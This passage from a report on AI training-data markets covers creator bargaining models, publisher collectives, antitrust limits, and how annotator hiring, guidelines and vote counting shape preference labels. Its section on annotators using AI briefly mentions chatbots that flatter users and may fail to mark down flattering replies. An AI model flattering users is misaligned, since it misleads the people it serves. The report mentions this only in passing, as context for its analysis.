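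The paper concludes that neither regulation nor open models would be a sufficient alternative. Regulators would have to overcome the developers' political influence and coordinate across countries. Open models would spread power only if they kept up with the best closed ones and people without much capital could profit from them.

How far AI concentrates power depends largely on whether money remains the bottleneck once analysis is cheap. That seems likely in drug development, where someone still has to pay for clinical trials, and less likely in software, where a small team can act on a good idea. The paper doesn't estimate either effect, or how much bargaining would raise pay. The case for organising doesn't depend on a capital singularity, because sellers of overlapping work, like the ten publishers, get less by bargaining separately than together. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote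 that organised sellers could go too far and create a "labor cartel".

### An intermediary with a two-part price

Dai and colleagues find that a single AI firm underpays creators and loses original work as a result. To correct this, they design an intermediary that represents all the creators and uses two kinds of payment.

One payment is a unit price for effort, set so that the last unit costs a creator exactly what it is worth to the firm. This price leads to the level of effort that is best for everyone combined, but it can leave the firm with no profit. If all the creators are original, the firm pays 1 for every unit of effort worth 1 and has no reason to take part. The intermediary therefore adds a fixed payment, which can go in either direction. This payment divides the gain without changing how hard anyone works, because it doesn't depend on effort.

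The firm and the intermediary bargain over the total gain. The intermediary then divides the creators' share among them using a rule inspired by the Aumann–Shapley value, which is related to the Shapley value. The rule treats everyone's effort as rising together from zero in small steps, and credits each creator with what their effort adds at each step. Conformists get some credit for the early steps, when their work was not yet redundant.

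The earlier example had one original creator and 100 conformists. With an even split, no running costs and no income for anyone if talks fail, the intermediary changes the results as follows:

| Gain after costs | Firm sets the price | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Original creator | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 100 conformists together | 0.047 | 0.360 |
| AI firm | 0.910 | 0.610 |
| Total | 1.082 | 1.220 |

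Bargaining together doubles the original creator's gain and increases the conformists' gain more than sevenfold. The conformists benefit most because they had the least bargaining power alone.

Dai and colleagues describe the intermediary as subsidising innovative work, but in this example the original creator pays a fixed fee of 0.25 out of unit payments of 1.00, while the conformists receive fixed payments of 0.28 on top of 0.16. The original creator still earns far more than any single conformist. An original creator with well-paid work elsewhere could get a subsidy instead, because the intermediary has to offer at least as much as that work pays.

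The intermediary in the model knows how original each creator is, what their effort costs and what they could earn elsewhere. A real one would depend partly on what its members told it, and they would have reason to overstate their originality. The model's intermediary also passes on the money faithfully, whereas the managers of a real organisation might favour its largest members or overpay themselves. Dai and colleagues offer the design as a benchmark, not a finished policy. They leave open whether creators would join voluntarily, and how to set prices if AI companies become the main customers for new writing. Text written only for training would be hard to price because, unlike a novel, it has no sales to readers that indicate its worth.

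### Licensing collectives

American songwriters have long licensed their music through organisations such as ASCAP and BMI, which sell permission to use all their members' songs at once. According to Dai and colleagues, such bodies mainly spare both sides thousands of separate negotiations. That would help small publishers whose archives would earn too little to justify paying a lawyer to negotiate, but it doesn't by itself offset a powerful buyer's bargaining advantage.

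RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, wants to sell a similar licence to AI companies. It has about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, reported in 2026 that the members were still reviewing the licence and no developer could buy it yet.

Denmark is a better test of bargaining as a bloc, because its collective, DPCMO, represents almost the whole national news industry, including the public broadcaster. DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts they show, though it still disagrees with Google about the final price. It also has a deal with ProRata for a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content. Neither DPCMO nor any individual Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the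 Reuters Institute that OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them. In February 2026 the collective announced that it was suing OpenAI.

The Danish publishers have stayed together, so defection can't explain this result. OpenAI can probably do well without a deal. It has already trained on the articles, it may expect to win in court, and a chatbot without Danish news is still useful to Danes. Holding out may also have cost some members money. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, observes that OpenAI tends to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, so the largest Danish publisher might have had a deal by now if it had negotiated alone.

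### SPUR

Five British news organisations launched the publishers' coalition Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including The New York Times (The Straits Times, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*, 2026). One of the new members is a network of 120 small and local publishers, and Granger (2026), in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*, says membership gives them a voice in talks with AI companies. The owner of the Daily Mail joined the board in November (Owen, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, 2026).

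SPUR's members have not promised to defend one another, although some supporters call it the "NATO of news". SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* states that it isn't a collective licensing organisation and that members control their own deals. It won't seek to set prices either, according to Press Gazette's *UK news giants form Nato for news group to defend against AI*. A developer can therefore still make deals with SPUR's members one at a time, and its F is as high as before.

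SPUR mainly tries to give publishers better information. In October it released a standard under which AI companies would record when their systems retrieve, cite and use news (Granger 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). David Buttle, one of SPUR's organisers, wants publishers to charge for each use instead of each time a crawler copies a page. If a developer copied an article once, stored it and used it in 1,000 answers, the publisher would get one cent at a rate of one cent per copy, but $10 at one cent per use.

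Such records would help publishers that know much less than developers about what their work is worth. But developers would have to keep and share them, and in October SPUR was still inviting technology companies to join an advisory board. SPUR has announced no payments.

Publishers that can get deals alone are the most sceptical of collective bargaining. Le Monde has contracts with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked in June what SPUR could add to them. Douglas McCabe, an executive at the Guardian, which co-founded SPUR, said that collective licensing "will minimise the outcome". *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026) reports both remarks.

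### Unions and data strikes

Unions have won more from employers that use AI than from the developers that train it. After a 118-day strike in 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA got film studios to agree not to make a digital replica of an actor without consent and payment. The Hollywood writers' union settled its strike that year without winning any payment for AI training, though it reserved the right to argue that studios may not use scripts to train AI.

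Data workers have had less success. Appen's American raters won a raise in 2023, but Google ended its contract with Appen a year later. In Nairobi, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for contractors of Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted in May 2023 to form a union. Their clearest gains have been in court, where judges ruled that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya even though a contractor had hired them. A union at a single vendor is vulnerable because the developer can move the work to another vendor. To counter this, the union would need members at several vendors or a promise from the developer itself.

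In a data strike, people withhold data instead of labour from a company. Vincent and other researchers simulated such strikes against recommender systems in 2019 and found they could be effective. A film site needs each user's own ratings to predict what that user likes, but a language model can usually learn the facts in one person's data from someone else's.

It can also be too late for contributors to withhold their work. In May 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, tried to delete or deface their answers after the site made a deal with OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts. The users had given the site a permanent licence to their answers, so they could withhold only new ones.

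Refusing future training may soon be easier to coordinate. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic say they will honour a single opt-out that a site can add to its crawler instructions, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. But this may matter little to developers, since Fan and colleagues' small models performed as well when trained without data from sites that block crawlers. A joint refusal by medical publishers would probably have a greater effect, because their work was harder to replace.

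### When joint bargaining breaks the law

Independent businesses that agree on prices usually break competition law, even when their customer is much more powerful than they are. Vincent and colleagues suspect that this is the most basic obstacle to collective bargaining over information, because suppliers who fear prosecution won't organise. They want regulators to say explicitly which arrangements are safe. Dai and colleagues think an intermediary like theirs would probably need an exemption written into law, which several American schemes for licensing music and broadcasts already have.

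The Clayton Act of 1914 and later laws exempt American workers who organise over pay from antitrust law, but courts have mostly applied the exemption to employees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers ran their own practices, so the court treated their strike as illegal price-fixing. In 2022, however, a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly refuse to race in a dispute over pay, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about their labour.

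An annotator at Mercor can't be sure which of these precedents a court would follow. Contractor status may therefore leave annotators without a clear right to strike, as well as without the minimum wage.

The European Commission gave clearer answers in its 2022 guidelines on the solo self-employed, meaning people who work alone and mainly sell their own labour. These workers can make collective agreements about working conditions without breaking EU competition law if their situation resembles an employee's. This includes those who work through a digital labour platform and those who get at least half of their work income from one customer. Many annotators in the EU should qualify. Publishing companies don't, and the guidelines don't cover annotators in Kenya or the Philippines who work for EU clients.

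The most relevant guidance for US copyright holders is the Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training. The Office does not consider collective licences inherently anticompetitive as long as buyers can still get a licence directly from each owner. It asks the Justice Department for further guidance and favours letting voluntary licensing develop before the government steps in.

The condition about direct licences protects buyers from a cartel, but it also lets members defect, which can break up a bloc. Ten publishers could legally offer a joint licence for 50, and the developer could legally ignore it and offer one of them 12.5 for a direct licence. A collective that meets this condition can save everyone the cost of negotiating, but it can hardly threaten to withhold all ten archives.

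SPUR's decision to set standards rather than prices is easier to defend. Under the EU's guidelines on agreements between competitors, a joint standard generally doesn't restrict competition if it meets certain conditions. One condition, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines standardisation agreements*, is that participants disclose in good faith any intellectual property that users of the standard would need.

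### Australia's bargaining code

A government can also make the buyer negotiate. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in 2021, lets a minister designate a digital platform. The platform must then bargain with news businesses, which may negotiate jointly. If talks fail, each side makes a final offer and an arbitrator chooses one of them. This gives the platform less reason to refuse a deal, because it may have to pay what the news businesses proposed.

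At first, the threat of designation was enough to get Google and Meta to make deals with publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, then restored it after the government amended the bill. A Treasury review in 2022 counted more than 30 agreements between publishers and Google or Meta, although no minister had designated either company. Rod Sims, who headed the competition regulator at the time, estimated that the agreements were worth more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are secret, so outsiders can't check that figure or how much of the money paid for journalism.

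The platforms still chose many of their partners. Meta refused to make a deal with SBS, one of Australia's two public broadcasters. Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, got deals by negotiating for its members as a group. This suggests that lawful collective bargaining can help publishers too small to get attention alone.

In 2023 Canada passed a law similar to Australia's. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Google probably had more to lose, because people expect a search engine to find news. Having shown in Canada that it could do without news, Meta announced in March 2024 that it wouldn't renew its Australian agreements. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could offset by paying publishers. A platform would owe the charge whether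 or not it carried news, so it couldn't avoid the charge by blocking news.

Required bargaining raised payments while the platforms wanted to keep news, but failed when Meta preferred to drop it. An AI developer could respond similarly by leaving a country's newspapers out of its chatbot's answers. But it couldn't easily remove articles from a model it had already trained, so a code that covered past training would be harder to avoid. This is untested, because both countries' laws were about news on search engines and social media.

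### Payment that replaces sales

Compensation can also change what a platform wants to sell. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a site like the photo library Shutterstock, where customers can buy a creator's picture or have the site's AI generate one. The site has two creators, one better than the other, and trains its AI on their work. It sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Customers' tastes differ, and the AI can match each customer's taste exactly, while creators can match it only roughly. Creators bear a cost to stay on the site, and take their training data with them if they leave.

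Without compensation, creators earn money only from sales. If the weaker creator sold nothing, she would leave and the AI would get worse. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for her to sell a few and just cover her costs.

When the platform has to share its AI revenue, that income covers her costs. She stays even if nobody buys her pictures, so the platform raises their price and sells more AI pictures. One of the paper's numerical examples gives these results:

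| | No compensation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of an AI picture | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weaker creator's share of purchases | 5% | 0% |
| Better creator's share | 35% | 7.5% |
| AI's share | 60% | 92.5% |
| Creators' combined gain | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Customers' gain | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Platform's profit | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The AI takes over most of the market even though it is no better or cheaper than before. The total rises because more customers get a picture that exactly fits their taste, but the platform charges them its full value to them. In this example the platform earns less with compensation, so it would pay creators only if the law required it to. If AI quality rose by another 0.15, the better creator would also lose all her sales, and both creators would earn only their share of AI revenue.

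The result depends on each creator's data being important to the platform's AI. With only two creators, the platform has to protect the weaker one's sales to keep her data. A real photo library has many contributors, and losing one would barely affect its AI. The library might let that contributor's sales collapse without compensating her, and paying her would then benefit her with no offsetting loss. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the platform also has less incentive to protect creators' sales if it can keep using the pictures of those who leave.

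For the model to apply, the platform must also control the price of creators' work. Shutterstock can set that price, but OpenAI can't raise the price of a newspaper subscription to push readers towards ChatGPT. The model therefore fits companies that own both a marketplace and an AI system better than it fits most licensing deals.

Luo and colleagues find that the result holds, up to a point, if customers find the AI harder to use. In their numerical example, the weaker creator sells again only if the effort of writing prompts takes away about 0.36, or two thirds, of what an AI picture is worth to customers. They also try paying creators according to how much their data improves the AI. The weaker creator still loses her sales, and if her data adds very little, what she is paid may not cover her costs.

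The model holds the creators' share of revenue fixed, at 30 percent in the numerical example. A real platform might later cut a creator's share to 10 percent, because a creator who has lost all her customers has a poor fallback. A law that required compensation might therefore have to protect the rate as well as the right to be paid. The model also leaves out whether she would keep making good pictures that nobody buys.

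### Small developers and open models

A flat fee that OpenAI would hardly notice could stop a university from training a model at all. If a bloc charges every developer $10 million, it may be left with only the largest ones as customers, and their buyer power will grow. The bloc could instead charge a percentage of revenue, or a fee for each answer, so that a developer with few users would pay little. Vincent and colleagues advise small developers to work with a few intermediaries that hold the data they need.

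Open models are harder to charge for because a developer can't count how often people use a model once anyone can download it, and may earn nothing from that use. Vincent and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could put some data into a commons free for everyone except the market leaders. That would keep small and open projects supplied with data, but a market leader could still learn from an open model trained on it. The licence would have to cover this indirect use too, and somebody would have to enforce it.

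### Dividing the money

Suppose an eleventh publisher joins the ten. Its archive is unlike any of theirs and adds 20 whatever else the developer has. Bargaining alone, this publisher would get half of that, or 10. The enlarged bloc is worth 119.9 and gets about 60. If the members share equally, each receives about 5.5, so the eleventh publisher would do better bargaining alone.

Dividing by Shapley value gives that publisher 10 and the others 5 each. This split is fair by the Shapley standard, but the unusual publisher gets only what it could get alone, so even a small membership fee would be a reason not to join. The publishers that are easy to replace get all the gains from bargaining together. A local newspaper may therefore be right to want collective licensing, while Le Monde and the Guardian may well also be right that it would do little for them.

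Usage records offer another way to divide the money, but this method can pay as much for a summary as for the original work. ProRata promises publishers half the revenue from the adverts in its AI search tool, split according to how much each publisher's content contributed to each answer. If one newspaper spent three months uncovering a scandal and nine others each spent an hour summarising its report, an answer might draw equally on all ten, and each would then get a tenth of the publishers' half.

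## How hiring, instructions and vote counting select annotators' judgments

Annotators sell their judgment as well as their time, but a developer that buys ratings gets only some of the opinions people hold. Which opinions it gets depends on whom the vendor hires, which answers the instructions favor, and how the developer combines several annotators' answers into one label.

Suppose 42 percent of qualified people prefer answer B to answer A. A vendor offers $20 an hour, and the 40 percent of people who would need $30 turn the job down. If 60 percent of those people prefer B, only 30 percent of the remaining raters do. A third of these B supporters then choose A anyway, because they think the client prefers it and they could lose the job over a low quality score, so only 20 percent of raters choose B. The vendor asks three raters about each question and keeps the majority's choice, so B wins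 10.4 percent of the time.

### Who takes the job

The early preference datasets came from few people. For its InstructGPT paper (2022), which set out the training method behind ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them partly for how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Anthropic's HH dataset, from the same year, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

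PRISM (2024), an academic project, recruited much more widely. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), it had 1,500 participants from 75 countries. But 99 percent of its comparisons were in English, so it could only include people comfortable rating English text.

Meta researchers tried to fix this with Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

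Most annotation projects recruit narrowly. The five-person panels in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) came from a professional annotation company. Every annotator had a bachelor's degree and at least two years' experience, and had to pass a trial round. These requirements are sensible for careful work, but they exclude most of the people who will use the finished model.

Even among professionals, annotation work attracts some more than others. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workers as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. A tax adviser with a full client list is less likely to sign up, and may have different ideas about what clients need from those who do.

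### Do different people rate differently?

Whom a vendor hires can affect the ratings it collects because people judge answers differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not in average scores.

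People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A vendor therefore can't capture women's views by adding one woman to a panel.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or white participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness scores by nearly 5 points. The effects were modest but held across seven models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, so the results partly depend on how it rates toxicity.

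Hiring experts instead of crowdworkers changes the labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of answers. There were 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent, and the other differences involved ties.

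Yet both groups' labels put the six models in the dataset in the same order, because the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change the order 86 percent of the time. The differences may cancel out less for a developer that trains on individual labels, though Jha didn't test that.

Some judgments vary less with background. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected ten judgments on each scenario from a pool of 550 raters. Each rater chose the better of two actions, and all demographic groups were about equally likely to choose actions that showed a given trait. Groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios. But Ali and colleagues chose a contested subject and answers from a model without safety filters, so their study probably overstates the differences on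 everyday questions.

### What the instructions reward

Clients seldom ask annotators simply for their opinion. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 data workers, managers and clients. The workers used three platforms in Venezuela or worked for an outsourcing firm in Argentina, which the study calls Alamo.

Gonzalo, a worker who labelled hateful posts, said that under the client's rules "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. If he had followed his own judgment, the client would have marked his work wrong. Another client asked workers to sort faces into American racial categories that made little sense to many of the Latin Americans doing the sorting. A machine-learning engineer at a client company defined noise in the data as "what doesn't fit your guidelines".

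The platforms enforced these rules with accuracy scores. The scores were based on whether a worker gave the same answer when shown an item twice, whether the answer matched one already on file, and whether it matched what most other workers had said. The last check rewards people for predicting the majority. Workers wrote guides to help one another do that, because a low score could get them banned.

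Clients sometimes let annotators set the categories. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of an Argentine annotation company, a team counting vehicles chose five types and later added others, such as pick-ups and SUVs. Even then, team members kept trying to work out what the client would want.

Most of the tasks in these two studies were for systems that sort images or posts, and clients have good reason to want consistent labels for those. A self-driving car, for example, needs a single definition of an ambulance. It is less clear that one company should define good manners for a chatbot.

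Google's raters also have to choose whichever answer best fits the guidelines. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces Varsha Bansal's Guardian investigation, based on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One rater, Rachael Sawyer, said the rules changed in 2025 to let the model repeat a racial slur if the user had typed it first. A rater who finds that harmful still has to pass the answer. Google said its hate speech policies hadn't changed, and that ratings help it measure its systems but don't directly affect its models.

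Deadlines also affect what raters can notice. One GlobalLogic worker's time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words or more fell from 30 minutes to 15. In its guidelines for Bard, an earlier chatbot, Google told raters to judge some answers, including one about the dose of a blood pressure drug, from "current knowledge or quick web search", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 percent of American data workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Raters without adequate training may reward an answer because it sounds right.

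Detailed instructions don't remove disagreement. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, the task with the longest guidelines (27,529 characters) had the least agreement. At least four of the five annotators chose the same label on 44.8 percent of its items, compared with 89.9 percent for the task with the shortest guidelines. Harder tasks probably need longer guidelines, so the length may not have caused the disagreement.

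### How votes become a label

If 30 percent of people prefer answer B, a majority of three randomly chosen raters picks B 21.6 percent of the time. A majority of seven picks it 12.6 percent of the time, and a very large panel almost never does. This helps when B is a mistake, such as a wrong sum that 30 percent of people fail to notice, but when preferring B is a matter of taste or values, paying for more raters removes more of the minority's opinion.

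If 70 percent of people prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B, using one rater per question preserves B's 30 percent share of votes across many questions. This is also the cheapest method, and the HH and PRISM datasets both used it. But keeping minority votes in the data doesn't guarantee that the model will reflect them. A model trained to give the answer with the highest predicted approval will still choose A almost every time.

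Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, using ratings on a five-point scale. Each figure shows how far training reduced the model's toxicity score:

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use the first rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, although it also leaves one label per answer. It probably did well because an average reflects how strongly the minority feels. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority label is 2 and the average is 3. Keeping only unanimous ratings may have done poorly because raters disagreed on about 85 percent of the answers, which left only around 260 of the 1,761 examples. The experiment measured toxicity, not whether each method preserved each group's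 views, so it doesn't show which method represents people best.

Some vendors have raters settle disagreements by discussion. When two GlobalLogic raters differed, they met to reach a consensus, and one worker told The Guardian that the more domineering rater would bully the other into changing their answer. Answers changed under this pressure appear in the data as agreement. Casilli, a sociologist quoted in the investigation, said that people with more cultural capital or motivation can sway the group.

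### When experts write the criteria

Developers pay professionals to write rubrics because ordinary ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough. A rubric is an attempt to create a test for work such as a financial analysis or an advert. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on these workers, explains that a computer can test whether code runs, but there is no such test for these other tasks.

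Experts catch things that other people miss. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, a woman is deciding whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that she would qualify for a tax break on either date, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. Most homeowners would have been happy with that answer, and only someone who knew the rule would have marked it down.

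But professionals also decide how much each quality of an answer counts. Suppose doctors write a rubric with 5 points for accuracy, 4 for listing warning signs and 1 for plain language. An accurate answer that lists the warning signs but is hard to read gets 9 points, and an accurate, clear one that omits them gets 6. If patients compared the two, most might choose the clear one because they could follow it. The doctors may be right about which answer is safer, but they set the weight for clarity without asking patients how much it matters to them.

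In Jha's data, the two experts judging the same pair of answers disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. If a developer pays one expert to write a rubric, that expert's view becomes the standard for every answer the rubric grades.

Some professions have more influence than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have tasks covered by at least five questions in a set of 29 AI tests. By this measure, the tests cover 5 of 7 legal occupations but 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, and none in 6 of 22 job families. Mercor sells this kind of data, so it benefits from pointing out gaps. Its count also excludes the private rubrics developers use in training.

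Lay users and workers in poorer countries may lose influence as spending moves to credentialed experts. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, the writer whose Mercor projects kept ending, rated conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising English. She had to judge whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, and a learner in Hanoi might have judged it differently. But workers in poorer countries may not have had much influence to lose, given how little of Gonzalo's judgment reached the data.

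### When annotators use AI

Some annotators have used a model to do their ratings. On 14 September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, checking, among other things, that the chatbot doesn't flatter users too much. Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI to do the work. One said it was the surest way to get fired quickly. The projects can involve more than 10,000 people, but nobody has published the number fired.

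Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it hires people for their "expertise and judgement" and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. If a contractor asks a chatbot which reply is better, OpenAI gets the chatbot's judgment instead of the human judgment it paid for. This is a particular problem when a reply is flattering, because a chatbot that tends to flatter may not mark it down.

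A model's ratings also resemble some people's more than others'. The three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. A developer that pays for an expert who secretly uses AI may therefore get an opinion closer to a crowdworker's. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared small models' labels with those of people from different backgrounds and found that the closest group depended on the model and the data. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the labels were consistently least like those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa.

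Annotators' use of AI can also make the data look better than it is. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels on 10 to 20 percent of items, and cites earlier work in which people disagreed more than models do. If many annotators consulted chatbots, they would probably agree more often, and a vendor could mistake that for higher quality.

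The ban also stops the people who check contractors' work from using Grammarly or AI translation, which makes the job harder for anyone working in a second language. Nor can they use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and very fast work, so they could mistake an honest contractor's style for a chatbot's.

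Annotators can also give bad ratings without using AI. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Both the sabotage and the secret AI use show that companies can pay for annotators' time without getting their judgment.

### What buyer power adds

Much of this selection would happen even in a competitive market, because a small developer bidding against many others would still want guidelines, quality checks and a single label for each question.

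| Filter | What almost any buyer would do | What buyer power can add |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Look for people with the right skills who fit the budget | Offer less, so that more people decline |
| Instructions | Define the categories and check the work | Punish disagreement without losing many workers |
| Counting | Combine several answers into one label | Little directly |

Buyer power may affect who takes part less than it first appears, because buyers have the most power where few people leave when pay falls. In the opening example, 40 percent of people turned the job down at $20. With Mechanical Turk's supply elasticity of 0.1, cutting pay from $30 to $20 would reduce the amount of work supplied by only about 4 percent. Even if everyone who left preferred B, B's share would fall only from 42 to about 40 percent. Moving a project to another country could change the mix of raters far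 more, and a buyer without much power might also do that to save money.

The stronger effect is probably on annotators who stay. Suppose each disagreement with the client carries a 1 percent chance of removal from the platform. For an annotator who would lose $2,000 before finding other work, disagreeing costs $20 on average, which is more than an hour's pay for many raters. It would cost nothing if the annotator could start an equally good job tomorrow. Annotators with poor alternatives therefore have more reason to give the answer the client seems to want.

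Miceli and Posada provide the closest thing to direct evidence. A manager at Alamo, which recruits in slums as part of its social mission, said the company preferred not to hire applicants who might find work elsewhere. A Venezuelan worker with diabetes needed her earnings from the platform to pay for insulin. Another worker said that people could be banned just for asking a question. Miceli and Posada conclude that dependence makes workers obedient. The interviews support this, but the study doesn't measure how many labels would have been different if the workers had felt secure.

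GlobalLogic's raters had reason to be cautious too. AFP reported that almost 250 of them lost their jobs in September 2025 after several complained about pay. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that workers accused the company of suppressing discussion of pay and banning internal social channels. Two filed complaints with the US labour board. The dispute was about working conditions, so it is only indirect evidence that raters were afraid to disagree about an answer.

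Studies of crowdworkers suggest that people who can avoid a strict client often do. In *Boomerang* (2019), workers who could see how often each client rejected work chose clients with low rejection rates for 75 percent of 180 tasks. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that workers at risk of rejection tended to leave a task rather than change how they did it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that some workers avoid studies with several sessions because a rejection would damage their record.

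A strict client can therefore lose dissenting opinions even when workers have good alternatives, because the dissenters leave. But those alternatives let them work for a client with other guidelines, so their judgment may still influence another model. If only a few developers buy ratings and their guidelines are similar, switching clients doesn't make that much more likely.

### Better recruitment and better methods

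One reply is that developers can fix most of this without any change to the market. Meta has plenty of buyer power, yet its researchers paid for the Community Alignment dataset. Developers can also keep individual raters' views instead of only the majority's. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Jury learning preserves dissenting opinions, and models that learn each annotator's perspective can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

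Varied raters are of little use, however, if the answers they choose from are all alike. A rater who wants a chatbot to offer a grieving person religious comfort, for example, can't choose that answer if every option gives secular advice. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the default answers of 21 models. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' answers in English leaned secular and individualistic, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

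This has an easy technical fix. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent. Models fine-tuned on such sets learned the intended values much better. Because a model rather than people chose the preferred answers, the experiment shows that training can pick up a preference when some of the answers reflect it, but it doesn't show that paid raters would express that preference.

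Methods that track individuals also need a lot of data from each person. The median PRISM participant had 6 conversations, compared with 26 in Community Alignment. Collecting enough data is hard on projects that can end within a week. *Hidden Consensus* also warns that a developer may record everyone's views and still train its model towards a single answer.

The reply addresses hiring and counting better than it addresses insecurity. In the opening example, paying $30 and keeping every vote would raise B's share of the labels from 10.4 to 28 percent. The remaining gap, from 28 to 42 percent, comes from people who choose A to protect their jobs, and a method that learns each rater's perspective would learn those answers as if they were sincere. A developer could measure this effect by promising a randomly chosen half of its raters that disagreeing with the guidelines or the majority would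 not affect their pay or future work. Any difference between the two halves' answers would show how much opinion the threat of removal had been suppressing.

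## How written rules, AI feedback and missing text shift influence to developers

A developer can avoid most disagreement among raters by writing a rule for what makes an answer good and having a model apply it. Suppose 1,000 comparisons in a dataset depend on whether advice should be blunt or gentle, and raters are evenly divided. Human raters would choose each style about 500 times. If the developer writes "prefer the gentler answer" and a model applies that consistently, the gentler answer wins all 1,000 comparisons.

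### From a principle to training data

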